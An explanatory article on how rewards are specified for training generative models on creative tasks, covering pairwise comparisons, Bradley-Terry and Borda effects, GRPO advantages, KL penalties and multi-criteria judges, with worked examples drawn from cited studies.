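# Reward Specification for Creative Generative Tasks

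## Rewards for creative tasks and how models are trained on them

Reward specification means choosing the number that a model's training should increase. For a generative model, which produces text, images or other media, this number is a score for each output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Choosing how to score outputs is nearly trivial for arithmetic, but it is most of the problem for stories, poems and pictures, because many good answers exist and competent judges disagree about which is best.

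The problem is also common. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a study of training on short fiction and health questions, cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models is for open-ended tasks such as creative writing, advice, brainstorming and explanation.

### One prompt, four stories

Suppose a user types "Write a story" and a model produces four: a ghost story set in a lighthouse, a comedy about two sisters who inherit a flock of geese, a half-page fable, and a quiet account of a man's last day at work. All four are well made, and a reader could love any of them. If the user instead asks "What is 17 + 25?", any answer other than 42 is wrong, however well it is written.

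A program can grade the sum. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple version of the rule, in which the reward is +1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the known answer and −1 otherwise. This rule doesn't work for the story, which has no known answer to match. If a developer chose the ghost story as the reference, the other three would each get −1 for being different stories. Rules can still check a few things, such as length, but a story made up of the word "geese" repeated a thousand times would pass a test for a thousand words.

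*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) defines a task as verifiable when an output's correctness can be checked objectively against a definitive ground truth. It contrasts such tasks with those whose criteria are subjective, where the reward has to come from human feedback or a model of people's preferences. The boundary is blurry, and Jia and colleagues describe a spectrum with mathematics and code at one end, creative writing at the other, and question answering with loosely structured answers in between.

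Open-ended tasks are also difficult to reward because they tend to impose several requirements at once and to have several valid responses, as *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out. For example, a story prompt from *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) asks for a 1,000-word story on a suggested topic that is also engaging, creative, original, cohesive and entertaining. A program could check the length and perhaps the topic, but a reader has to judge the rest.

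The prompt x is the request, and an output y is whatever the model returns. The policy π is the model in training, viewed as a probability distribution, where π(y | x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with output y. For "Write a story", the policy spreads probability over an enormous number of possible stories, and training changes how probable each one is. The reward is the number that training tries to increase. A judge is any learned model that evaluates outputs, and a reward model is a judge that supplies the reward during training.

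Judges, like people, can evaluate outputs in two ways. A pointwise score is a number for one output, such as 7 out of 10 for a ghost story. A pairwise comparison is a judgment between two outputs, such as that the ghost story is better than a fable. In *Lecture 8*, from a course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and asks which is better. Most readers could pick one, even though they can't look up the answer.

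### Why people compare instead of scoring

Training large neural networks on such picks grew out of work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach behaviour that a person can recognise but not demonstrate. In their best-known example, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. A person repeatedly watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again.

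A reward for a backflip can be written by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team's announcement of the work, reports that the researchers spent two hours writing one. It succeeded, but they considered the flip much less elegant than the one trained from human comparisons, which took less than half the time. This is a good argument for the method, though it doesn't support the stronger claim, often repeated, that nobody could write such a reward.

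Christiano and colleagues also found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Comparisons were not always better training data, though. On the simulated robots, a judge that learned to predict comparisons worked much better than one that learned to predict numerical scores, probably because the scores varied so much in scale. On Atari games, neither kind of judge was consistently better.

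People comparing two clips of a robot could mark them as equally good, which the researchers recorded as a tie, or as impossible to compare, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the data. A reward model trained this way learns nothing from the pairs people decline to rank. This matters more for stories than for backflips, because people could often find two stories, such as a ghost story and a comedy, impossible to compare.

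The gap between recognising and producing good work seems to exist for fiction, at least among models. Motwani and colleagues had two sizes of the language model Qwen3 write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair of their own stories, and select the one with the most wins. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then judged the selected stories against a single-draw baseline. The selected stories won more than half the time even when there were only two to choose from, and the margin grew with the number of stories and the size of the model. Because the judge was also a model, this is evidence that the models' preferences agree, but only indirect evidence about human readers.

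### The training loop

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language, including two tasks close to fiction writing. In both, a version of the language model GPT-2 continued a short book excerpt for 24 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and hired labelers picked the best of four continuations. In one task they judged how positive the text was, and in the other how vividly it described the physical scene. The researchers asked labelers to choose the best continuation because people in early trials struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when giving absolute scores.

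Next they fitted a judge to the choices. The judge takes a prompt and a continuation and returns a number. Fitting adjusts the judge so that the continuation people picked tends to score highest of the four. (For pairs, the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which relates the probability that one continuation is preferred to the difference between the two scores.) Training could then proceed without the labelers. The policy produced a continuation, the judge scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring text more likely. This cycle repeated with new text.

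Training needs a judge because it uses far more episodes than people can rate. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human choices and 2 million training episodes, or 400 episodes per choice. Evaluators preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. But people often disagreed about the choices used for training. On four-way comparisons for sentiment, and for a summarising task, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labelers on sentiment 38% of the time. People presumably find it easier to agree on whether a passage sounds cheerful than on whether a story is good.

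Developers may also need to keep collecting human judgments as the policy changes, because the judge was fitted only on the kind of output the policy produced earlier. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. But Ziegler and colleagues found that, for the two style tasks, human choices collected before training worked about as well as choices collected throughout.

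This sequence is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. Human choices are no longer the only way to get a judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the newer practice of giving a language model a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and combining its scores on those criteria into one number. Motwani and colleagues use a frozen copy of the model they are training as the judge. The loop stays much the same, and its last step still needs a number for each output.

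### What the update tries to maximise

A policy that chased the judge's score without restraint could drift into text that no longer reads like language. The standard objective therefore subtracts a cost for drifting. In the form given by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

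Here r(x, y) is the reward for output y on prompt x, and E is the average over prompts from the training set and outputs that the policy produces. The reference model, π_ref, is usually the policy before reinforcement learning began. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own outputs. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement.

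In practice, training subtracts the penalty from each output's reward. If the lighthouse story has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3, and the story's net reward is r − 2.3β. With β at 0.1, the judge's score must be 0.23 points higher to offset the penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model and gives the judge's scores less influence.

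Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for three purposes. It preserves some randomness in the outputs, and it keeps the policy in the region where the judge's scores are still valid. Because their labelers judged only style, the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, which the reward did not cover.

Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted β during training to hold the drift at a target. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that developers now tend to use a small fixed β, that many recipes for verifiable tasks have no penalty at all, and that the recent Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were trained without one. Lambert attributes this to verifiable rewards being much less prone to over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a higher reward means better work. That reasoning doesn't apply to stories, where the reward comes from a learned judge.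 The objective that Motwani and colleagues give for short fiction still has no KL term. As a safeguard, they add new criteria to the judge's rubric as training proceeds.

### Grading on a curve

The objective sets a target and leaves open how to reach it. An update needs to know whether an output did better or worse than expected, and the older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt it samples a group of G outputs, has the judge score them all, and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of output i is

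A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit on how far one step can go. In the basic version every token in an output gets the same advantage, so the best sentence in a losing story goes down with the rest of it. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments sampled 64 outputs per question.

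If the judge gives the four stories 6, 7, 7 and 8, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Adding two points to every score would not change the advantages, because they depend only on differences between outputs for the same prompt. This suits a judge that learned from comparisons between such outputs. For the same reason, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, which aims to have a cheap grader imitate an expert one, says the two need to agree on advantage, though their absolute scores can differ.

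Advantages within a group sum to zero, so whenever one story has a positive advantage, at least one other must have a negative one, however good it is. When all four answers to an arithmetic problem are correct, they earn equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and the rewards stop pushing the model toward or away from any answer. A judge that scores stories on a fine scale will rarely give all four the same score, so training continues to favor some stories over others even when all four are good.

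Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between scores. If the judge had scored the stories 6.9, 7, 7 and 7.1, the advantages would again be −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so a difference of a tenth of a point, which may be noise, would affect the update as much as a full point. Motwani and colleagues use a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean but skips the division, so small score differences produce small advantages.

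Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of outputs that people have already compared. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the other, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. DPO has the same KL-penalised objective, but in place of a learned reward it uses the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for an output and the reference model's, multiplied by β.

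These methods all assume that someone has settled what a higher score means. Lambert's *Lecture 8* says a single reward has to account for helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and even the interface the annotator used. It is therefore unclear what the lighthouse story's 8 means if one reader gave it for the prose and another would have given it a 5. Asking readers to compare stories avoids the need for a common scale, but it is not obvious how much information a record of wins and losses can add, or whether it can show that either story was any good. A training run may also query the judge millions of times, which raises the question of how the stories will change as the policy learns what the judge scores highly.

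## How one score merges different judges and criteria

A score of 8 for the lighthouse story merges the views of many readers and the qualities that each reader weighs. Training can't later separate them. In a typical training run, nobody writes down how either is combined. The fitting procedure determines how the readers' views are combined, and each reader weighs the qualities in their head.

### How pooled choices become a ranking

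Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the fitting procedure does when people disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but never reaches the reward model. An obvious example is the judge's identity, since developers usually pool choices anonymously. The instructions a judge was following, or even the day of the week, would also count. According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), current preference tuning generally assumes that everyone has the same preferences, and combines annotators' judgments by majority vote or by merging their rankings.

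Suppose that p(a, b) is the share of pooled comparisons in which output a beats output b. In the Bradley-Terry model, a beats b with probability σ(s_a − s_b), where s is an output's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Fitting looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. At that point the following holds for every output a, with both sums running over its rivals b:

Σ σ(s_a − s_b) = Σ p(a, b)

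The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a against its rivals, and the right side is the number a actually gets. The fitted model matches these totals even if it gets individual pairings wrong, so the output with the higher average win rate always gets the higher score. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count, in which a candidate earns a point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a judge that can assign any score to any output, so it describes real reward models only approximately.

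The rule can produce surprising results. Take only the ghost story (A), the comedy (B) and the fable (C) from earlier. Suppose 60% of readers rank them A > B > C, and the other 40% rank them B > C > A.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost story (A) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Comedy (B) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Fable (C) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The comedy ranks first, although 60% of readers prefer the ghost story to it. If the ghost story's score is set at 0, the fitted scores are about 0.30 for the comedy and −1.24 for the fable, so the model predicts that the comedy beats the ghost story 58% of the time. The true figure is 40%. If the fable is removed, the ghost story wins 60% of the remaining comparisons and ranks first, even though no reader's preferences have changed.

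The comedy is a reasonable winner, since every reader ranks it first or second, while 40% put the ghost story last. It is harder to defend a result that depends on a fable nobody ranks first. In a real dataset, the result would depend in the same way on whichever other outputs the model happened to produce when developers collected comparisons. The result also depends on how often each pair is compared. If nearly all the comparisons had been between the ghost story and the comedy, the ghost story would have won.

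A data-cleaning step can also change the result. If the developers first take a majority vote on each pair, the ghost story beats both the comedy and the fable, so a score fitted to those verdicts ranks it first. (Majority verdicts can also form a cycle, leaving no winner.) Both procedures are ordinary practice, and a developer could easily choose between them without noticing that the choice affects whose taste counts.

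The Borda winner can have a lower average value than another output, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show. In their example, 60% of people value one output at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Nine in ten value a second output at 3 and the others value it at 1. Everyone values a third at 2. The first has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers it to each of the others, but the second has the highest Borda count.

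Changing the voting rule wouldn't fully solve this, because comparisons don't record how much people care. If half the readers value the ghost story 3 points above the comedy and the other half value it 1 point below, the ghost story is ahead by a point on average. If the gaps were 1 point above and 3 points below, the comedy would be ahead by a point. Readers split 50–50 in both cases, so no method that uses only their choices can distinguish them.

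When a single score merges readers' different preferences badly, some readers get a somewhat worse story. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly wealthy customers to stop mentioning grants for low-income students. This helps the wealthy majority slightly and hurts the low-income minority a lot.

People can also benefit from misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. If the 60% who love the ghost story claimed to prefer the fable to the comedy, the average win rates would become 0.6 for the ghost story, 0.5 for the fable and 0.4 for the comedy, and their favorite would win. Hired annotators probably have little reason to do this, but users who know that their votes train a product might.

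### Three ratings for one design

Even a single judge has to combine criteria, and some of the best data on this comes from commercial design. For *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (June 2026), Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues recruited 28 professionals in 13 countries through Contra, a network of independent creatives. The benchmark covers five domains: landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. In each domain, four models competed on prompts from three stages of a project: ideation, where a designer wants a direction worth developing; mockup, where that direction becomes a concrete design; and refinement, where something almost finished gets targeted fixes.

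For each of 93 prompts, the professionals compared every pair of outputs and picked the one they preferred, without a rubric. Then they rated each output from 1 to 5 on prompt adherence (how faithfully it follows the request), usability (whether it would work in a professional setting) and visual appeal (how interesting, cohesive and polished it looks). They also explained their choices in writing. The study collected 5,940 comparisons, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written responses.

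Two models can score about the same on one of the three ratings and differ on another. For advertising images at the refinement stage, Gemini 3 Image and Seedream 4.5 had almost the same average for prompt adherence (4.03 and 4.00), but Gemini scored 2.97 on visual appeal and Seedream scored 3.90.

A modest change in how criteria are weighted can change which model ranks first. In the published averages for advertising images at the ideation stage, GPT Image 1.5 scored 3.50 on adherence, 3.03 on usability and 2.93 on visual appeal, while Flux 2 Pro scored 3.27, 3.03 and 3.23. With equal weights, Flux 2 Pro leads by 3.18 to 3.15. Counting adherence twice puts GPT Image 1.5 ahead, 3.24 to 3.20. These gaps are far too small to show which model is better, but a reinforcement learning run would act on gaps of this size, so someone's choice of weights would influence what the trained model learns.

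The written comments suggest that professionals don't use fixed weights. Hopkins and colleagues describe a hierarchy, clearest for advertising images, in which professionals rank the usable outputs by prompt adherence and use visual appeal to decide close contests. In an ordinary weighted sum, however, enough visual appeal can make up for an unusable layout.

The professionals also agreed more at some stages than at others. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

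| | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Landing pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

For advertising images, agreement rose as the work neared completion and attention moved to things people can check, such as typography, which came up in 3% of comments at ideation and about 34% at refinement. For landing pages, agreement fell. Early on, the professionals mostly agreed on a single best page. By refinement, all four models produced pages that worked, with average ratings between 3.9 and 4.4, and people increasingly justified their picks by personal preference. Agreement can therefore change within a domain, depending partly on whether the outputs still contain mistakes that everyone can see.

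Hopkins and colleagues also report that no model led all three stages in any domain, which they consider their clearest evidence against a single quality score. I am more cautious about that finding than about the ratings.

 

For brand images, the leading model changes between stages when models are ranked by share of comparisons won, but Gemini 3 Image ranks first at every stage in another of the study's tables. For advertising images, GPT Image 1.5 leads or ties at every stage on share of comparisons won. The lead does change between stages for desktop apps, landing pages and product videos, but the models' ratings in those domains don't differ significantly at the mockup and refinement stages, so some of the changes could be chance.

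The sample is also small, with about five evaluators per domain and no repeated outputs for the same prompt. The researchers acknowledge that having so few participants limits the statistical significance of their results. The data support the separation between criteria better than any ranking of models.

### Is the disagreement just noise?

A skeptic could object that people are simply inconsistent, and that pooling many people's judgments removes the errors. This is correct under certain conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds random variation that is independent and has the same distribution for every output, the fitted scores rank outputs by their true average value. The Borda problem then disappears, and the way to handle disagreement is to collect more data.

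The condition is demanding because it requires the ghost story to divide readers no more than the fable does. An advertising image from the Human Creativity Benchmark shows how the condition can fail. One reviewer called the image "editorial and stylish", another thought it heavy and cheap-looking, and ratings of its visual appeal ranged from 1 to 4. The reviewers gave another model's image for the same prompt identical ratings for adherence and mostly favorable comments.

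Low agreement between judges can come from careless rating as well as from different tastes. Hopkins and colleagues report no repeat ratings, in which the same person judges the same outputs twice, so their agreement figures can't distinguish the two. Many of their reliability figures for individual models are close to zero, as we would expect under either explanation. The drop in agreement on landing pages is also ambiguous, because close comparisons are harder to judge and more open to taste.

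Better evidence comes from patterns in individual readers' preferences. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) measured 17 text features, such as sentence length, readability and variation in sentiment, across five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. It then trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two texts that person would prefer, and recorded which features the model relied on. The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich sentence structure. The second, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to thematic variety, rhythm and emotional range. The clustering used no information about the readers' backgrounds, so random choices are unlikely to explain why the groups matched expertise.

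In the same study, readers preferred AI texts 57.59% of the time in a dataset judged by business students and 2.16% of the time in one judged by literary experts. This gap may not reflect taste alone, because the texts also differed. The students compared a small language model with average writers, while the experts compared early chatbots with stories from *The New Yorker*. An experiment in which both groups read the same texts would better isolate any difference in taste.

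In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, from mathematics to humor. They split preference into what a program can check, what a written criterion can describe, what people share but the criteria miss, and a remainder made up of noise and personal taste. To measure the third part, they compared a model trained directly on the texts with one given only the texts' scores on the criteria. In humor, creative writing and peer review, between 61% and 85% of the predictable preference could be put into words. The gap between the two models tended to be larger in fields with more judges.

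A longer list of criteria therefore wouldn't fully solve the merging problem, because it would still miss some of what readers agree on. Rewards built from such lists also fail in other ways once a model is trained on them. Spangher and colleagues show that several other explanations don't account for the gap, but they don't claim to have shown that it is tacit knowledge. Because they combine noise and personal taste in one term, we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement is error, even with a dataset this large.

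Judges probably disagree both because they make errors and because their tastes differ. Collecting more judgments cancels out the errors, but where tastes differ, it only gives a more precise estimate of the same average.

### Scoring a range instead of a point

One response is to stop forcing each output into a single number. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced with their Borda result, the judge returns a range of possible scores for each output. In the simpler version this is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that a beats b is

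Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The method needs only ordinary comparisons. It can distinguish a divisive story from a mediocre one because their records differ. A mediocre story loses to strong rivals and beats weak ones, while a divisive story beats some strong rivals and loses to some weak ones.

This was tested on a case where the hidden context was known, a dataset of chatbot conversations in which some comparisons reward helpfulness and others reward harmlessness. GPT-3.5 relabeled half of the data so that the prompt wouldn't reveal which standard applied. With the bell-curve version, the text could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure shows that the method detected the mix of criteria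 without being given that information.

They also used the ranges to make a more cautious judge. On 187 pairs of responses to prompts meant to elicit harmful content, a standard judge trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of their range, rather than the middle, cut this to 13.4% for the better of two versions of the range-based judge. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from the cautious ranking, since both versions preferred the harmful response more often than the standard judge did when they ranked by the middle of the range.

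For stories, the same setting could do harm. Suppose the ghost story has a mean score of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the comedy has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The ghost story wins on the mean. The comedy wins at the 1st percentile, by 5.8 to 4.0, and the ghost story wins at the 90th, by 9.4 to 7.6. The low setting therefore favors stories that few people hate, even if fewer people love them, and the high setting does the reverse. The distribution makes this choice visible, but the developer still has to make it. The distribution also can't show whether a wide spread comes from differences in taste or from error, since the definition of hidden context includes both.

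Another approach fits the weights to each user. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), a user's reward is a weighted combination of base reward functions that all users share. The system learns the base functions from one set of users, then estimates a new user's weights from that person's choices. Some of the tests used a language model to simulate users who differed on seven attributes. This approach is the most direct answer to whose taste counts, at least for a product that has data on its users. It still depends on the first set of users, because the system can't learn a taste that no combination of the base functions can express.

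### Separate scores for shape, material and texture

Other researchers separate the criteria instead of the human judges. In *CREward*, Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues (2025) built a model that gives images of objects separate creativity scores for geometry, material and texture, plus an overall score. A chair can be creative for its twisted frame, its jelly-like material or the pattern on its surface.

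The study began with five annotators, each with more than four years of design training. For each of five kinds of object, such as chairs and handbags, they compared 100 pairs drawn from 25 images. The average rank correlation between two annotators was 0.65 for overall creativity, 0.71 for geometry, 0.63 for material and 0.46 for texture. Splitting the score therefore shows where annotators disagree, but it doesn't remove the disagreement, which was greater for texture than for overall creativity.

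The overall judgments also show how much weight people implicitly give each criterion. The annotators' overall rankings correlated more strongly with their geometry rankings (0.84) than with their material (0.65) or texture (0.58) rankings. A dataset of only overall preferences would therefore mostly record opinions about shape.

The trained judge leans further in that direction. Its overall score correlates at 0.80 with its geometry score, but only 0.44 with material and 0.39 with texture. Han and colleagues trained it on 5,000 pairs labeled by a single AI model, Gemma 3, rather than on the designers' choices. Material and texture came to count for less somewhere between the AI's labels and the fitted network, without anyone deciding that they should.

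Separate scores are useful because nobody has to combine them in advance. The researchers used each score to train a small add-on for an image generator, and each add-on works as a slider. A user can turn up creative geometry, leave texture alone, or mix several sliders, which means the user sets the weights when generating an image. Moving one slider often changes the other qualities too. The scores also reward novelty more than value, and can be high for an image that makes little sense as an object. The system's designers chose the three categories, so a user who cares whether the chair looks comfortable has no slider for that.

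### Combining a checked rule with a preference score

Some criteria can be checked without a learned model of taste. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a slogan for extreme sports equipment that must start with the letter X and have at most 15 words. A judge of writing quality gives 8.9 to an answer that follows both rules and 9.0 to one that breaks both. Training a policy on the quality score alone would therefore favor the slogan that breaks the rules.

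The usual fix is to average the quality score with a pass-or-fail check. Liao and colleagues point out that this can still reward violations when most of a group breaks the rules. Suppose three stories fail the check, with quality scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and a fourth passes with 0.5. Averaging gives 0.45, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.75. The group's mean is 0.34, so the rule-breaking story with 0.45 has a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely.

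Their method subtracts a penalty δ from every output that breaks a rule, and makes it just large enough to push all of them below the group's average. For n outputs with quality scores r_i, of which k break a rule, the penalty must satisfy

δ ≥ ( n · r_max + n · γ − Σ r_i ) / ( n − k )

where r_max is the highest score among the rule-breakers and γ, usually 0.5, is how far below the average they must end up. Take the four stories that scored 6, 7, 7 and 8, and suppose the prompt set a word limit that the last one exceeded. The penalty is (32 + 2 − 28) / 3 = 2. The scores become 6, 7, 7 and 6, with a mean of 6.5, and the story that was the group's best now has a negative advantage. If every story in a group breaks a rule, the formula has no solution, and the method discards the group.

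The researchers compared the options by training the language model Qwen2.5-32B. The first two columns show Claude models' scores for writing, and the last two show how well the trained model follows instructions.

| Reward used in training | WritingBench score | WriteEval wins over reference answers | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
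| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Rule check only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Equal average of both | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR without group filtering | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

Training on either signal alone worsened what the other measures, which is good evidence that a quality score alone doesn't enforce the rules. The full method beat the equal average on all four tests, but it also filters out groups that carry little information, such as those where every output scores very high or very low. Without that filter, the gain over averaging on WritingBench shrinks from 0.80 to 0.21 points, so most of the improvement in writing may have little to do with the penalty.

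Human evaluators compared outputs for 200 prompts. They preferred RLMR in 45.5% of comparisons with the quality-only model and 33.5% of comparisons with the equal average. The rest were ties or losses. The abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which presumably counts ties in some way.

The developers still set the most important weight by deciding that breaking any one rule counts as complete failure. They argue that partial compliance is no better than none in creative writing, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. In it, a doctor asks for a reply to a patient's thank-you letter, with exact opening and closing sentences. The quality-only model scored 3 for a warm letter that left out the required opening, while the model trained on the equal average scored 2 for a formulaic letter that included both sentences.

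The quality score also has all the problems described at the start of this section, because it comes from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to 200,000 pooled choices by people who considered quality, adherence, style and experience together. RLMR evaluates the checkable rules separately, but its quality score still combines different readers' preferences, and their judgments of prose and plot, into one number.

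## What pairwise comparisons determine and what they leave open

A list of wins and losses contains less information than a list of scores. The missing information matters little when a judge ranks answers to one prompt, but it matters more when developers use the judge's scores for anything else.

### Why comparing seems easier than scoring

The psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) described how to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. An observer only has to say which of two specimens is better. The same person doesn't always give the same answer when shown the same pair again, and Thurstone built the scale from this inconsistency. Two drawings are far apart on the scale if someone picks the same one nearly every time, and close together if the picks split evenly.

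Thurstone was less sure about extending the method from one observer to a group. He thought the extension was safe as long as prejudices for or against particular elements of a specimen didn't split the group. The lay readers and critics who want different things from a story are split in this way.

Creativity researchers also came to prefer relative judgments. In the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile developed from the late 1970s, people who know a field rate a set of works for creativity. They work independently and are given no training or definition of creativity. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011) explain in *Consensual Assessment* that judges should compare the works with one another rather than with an absolute standard, because most participants' work would score very low next to the greatest works in the field.

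This supports relative judgment in general, but not pairwise comparison specifically, because Amabile's judges still give each work a number. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, describe these ratings as measuring a work's creativity relative to the other works in the sample, so a 5 in one study need not match a 5 in another.

In direct tests, comparing items has mostly done better than scoring them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. Some workers gave each item a number, and others picked the higher of two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure errors the same way for both groups.

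| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was faster and produced fewer errors than rating in all seven tasks. But error fell least, by two percentage points, for taglines, the only creative task. Taglines have no correct answer, so their "error" is how often people disagreed. Each comparison also provides only one bit of information, while a rating from 0 to 100 can provide several. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparing is better only when it is sufficiently less noisy than rating, which the tagline result doesn't establish.

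The evidence from painting is stronger. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective criteria, such as artistic conception. Each expert made about 24 comparisons per painting on each criterion but gave only one rating. The researchers report that comparisons still produced higher agreement when they equalised the number of judgments.

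A forced choice can also create a preference where there was hardly any. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language models scored pairs of responses on a 10-point scale, and the average gap was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Neither model's scores differed significantly between the two sets of responses. When the same models had to choose, they still picked a winner, and they often picked a different one on repeated trials, including where the scores were almost equal. The painting experts could declare a tie, which partly avoids this problem.

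### From win rates to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which the previous section used to turn comparisons into scores, began as a way to rank players. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo devised it for chess in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. If r(a) is the score of output a, then

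P(a beats b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) as before

Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The gap that corresponds to a win rate p is the log-odds, ln( p / (1 − p) ). Thurstone's model uses a normal curve in place of σ, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar results.

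To train a judge, developers minimise −ln σ( r(winner) − r(loser) ) over the recorded choices. If the judge scores the winner 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the winner 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that this assumes every output has a fixed true value for its prompt, which each annotator sees with some personal bias. The difference between an annotator's biases on the two outputs being compared must follow the same distribution for every pair. Stories that divide readers break this assumption, for the reason given in the previous section.

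Stories also differ from chess players in how often they are compared. Sun and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two language models' answers, which had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. In a typical preference dataset, each output appears in only one comparison, so the judge can score a story only because it has learned from thousands of other pairs which features tend to win.

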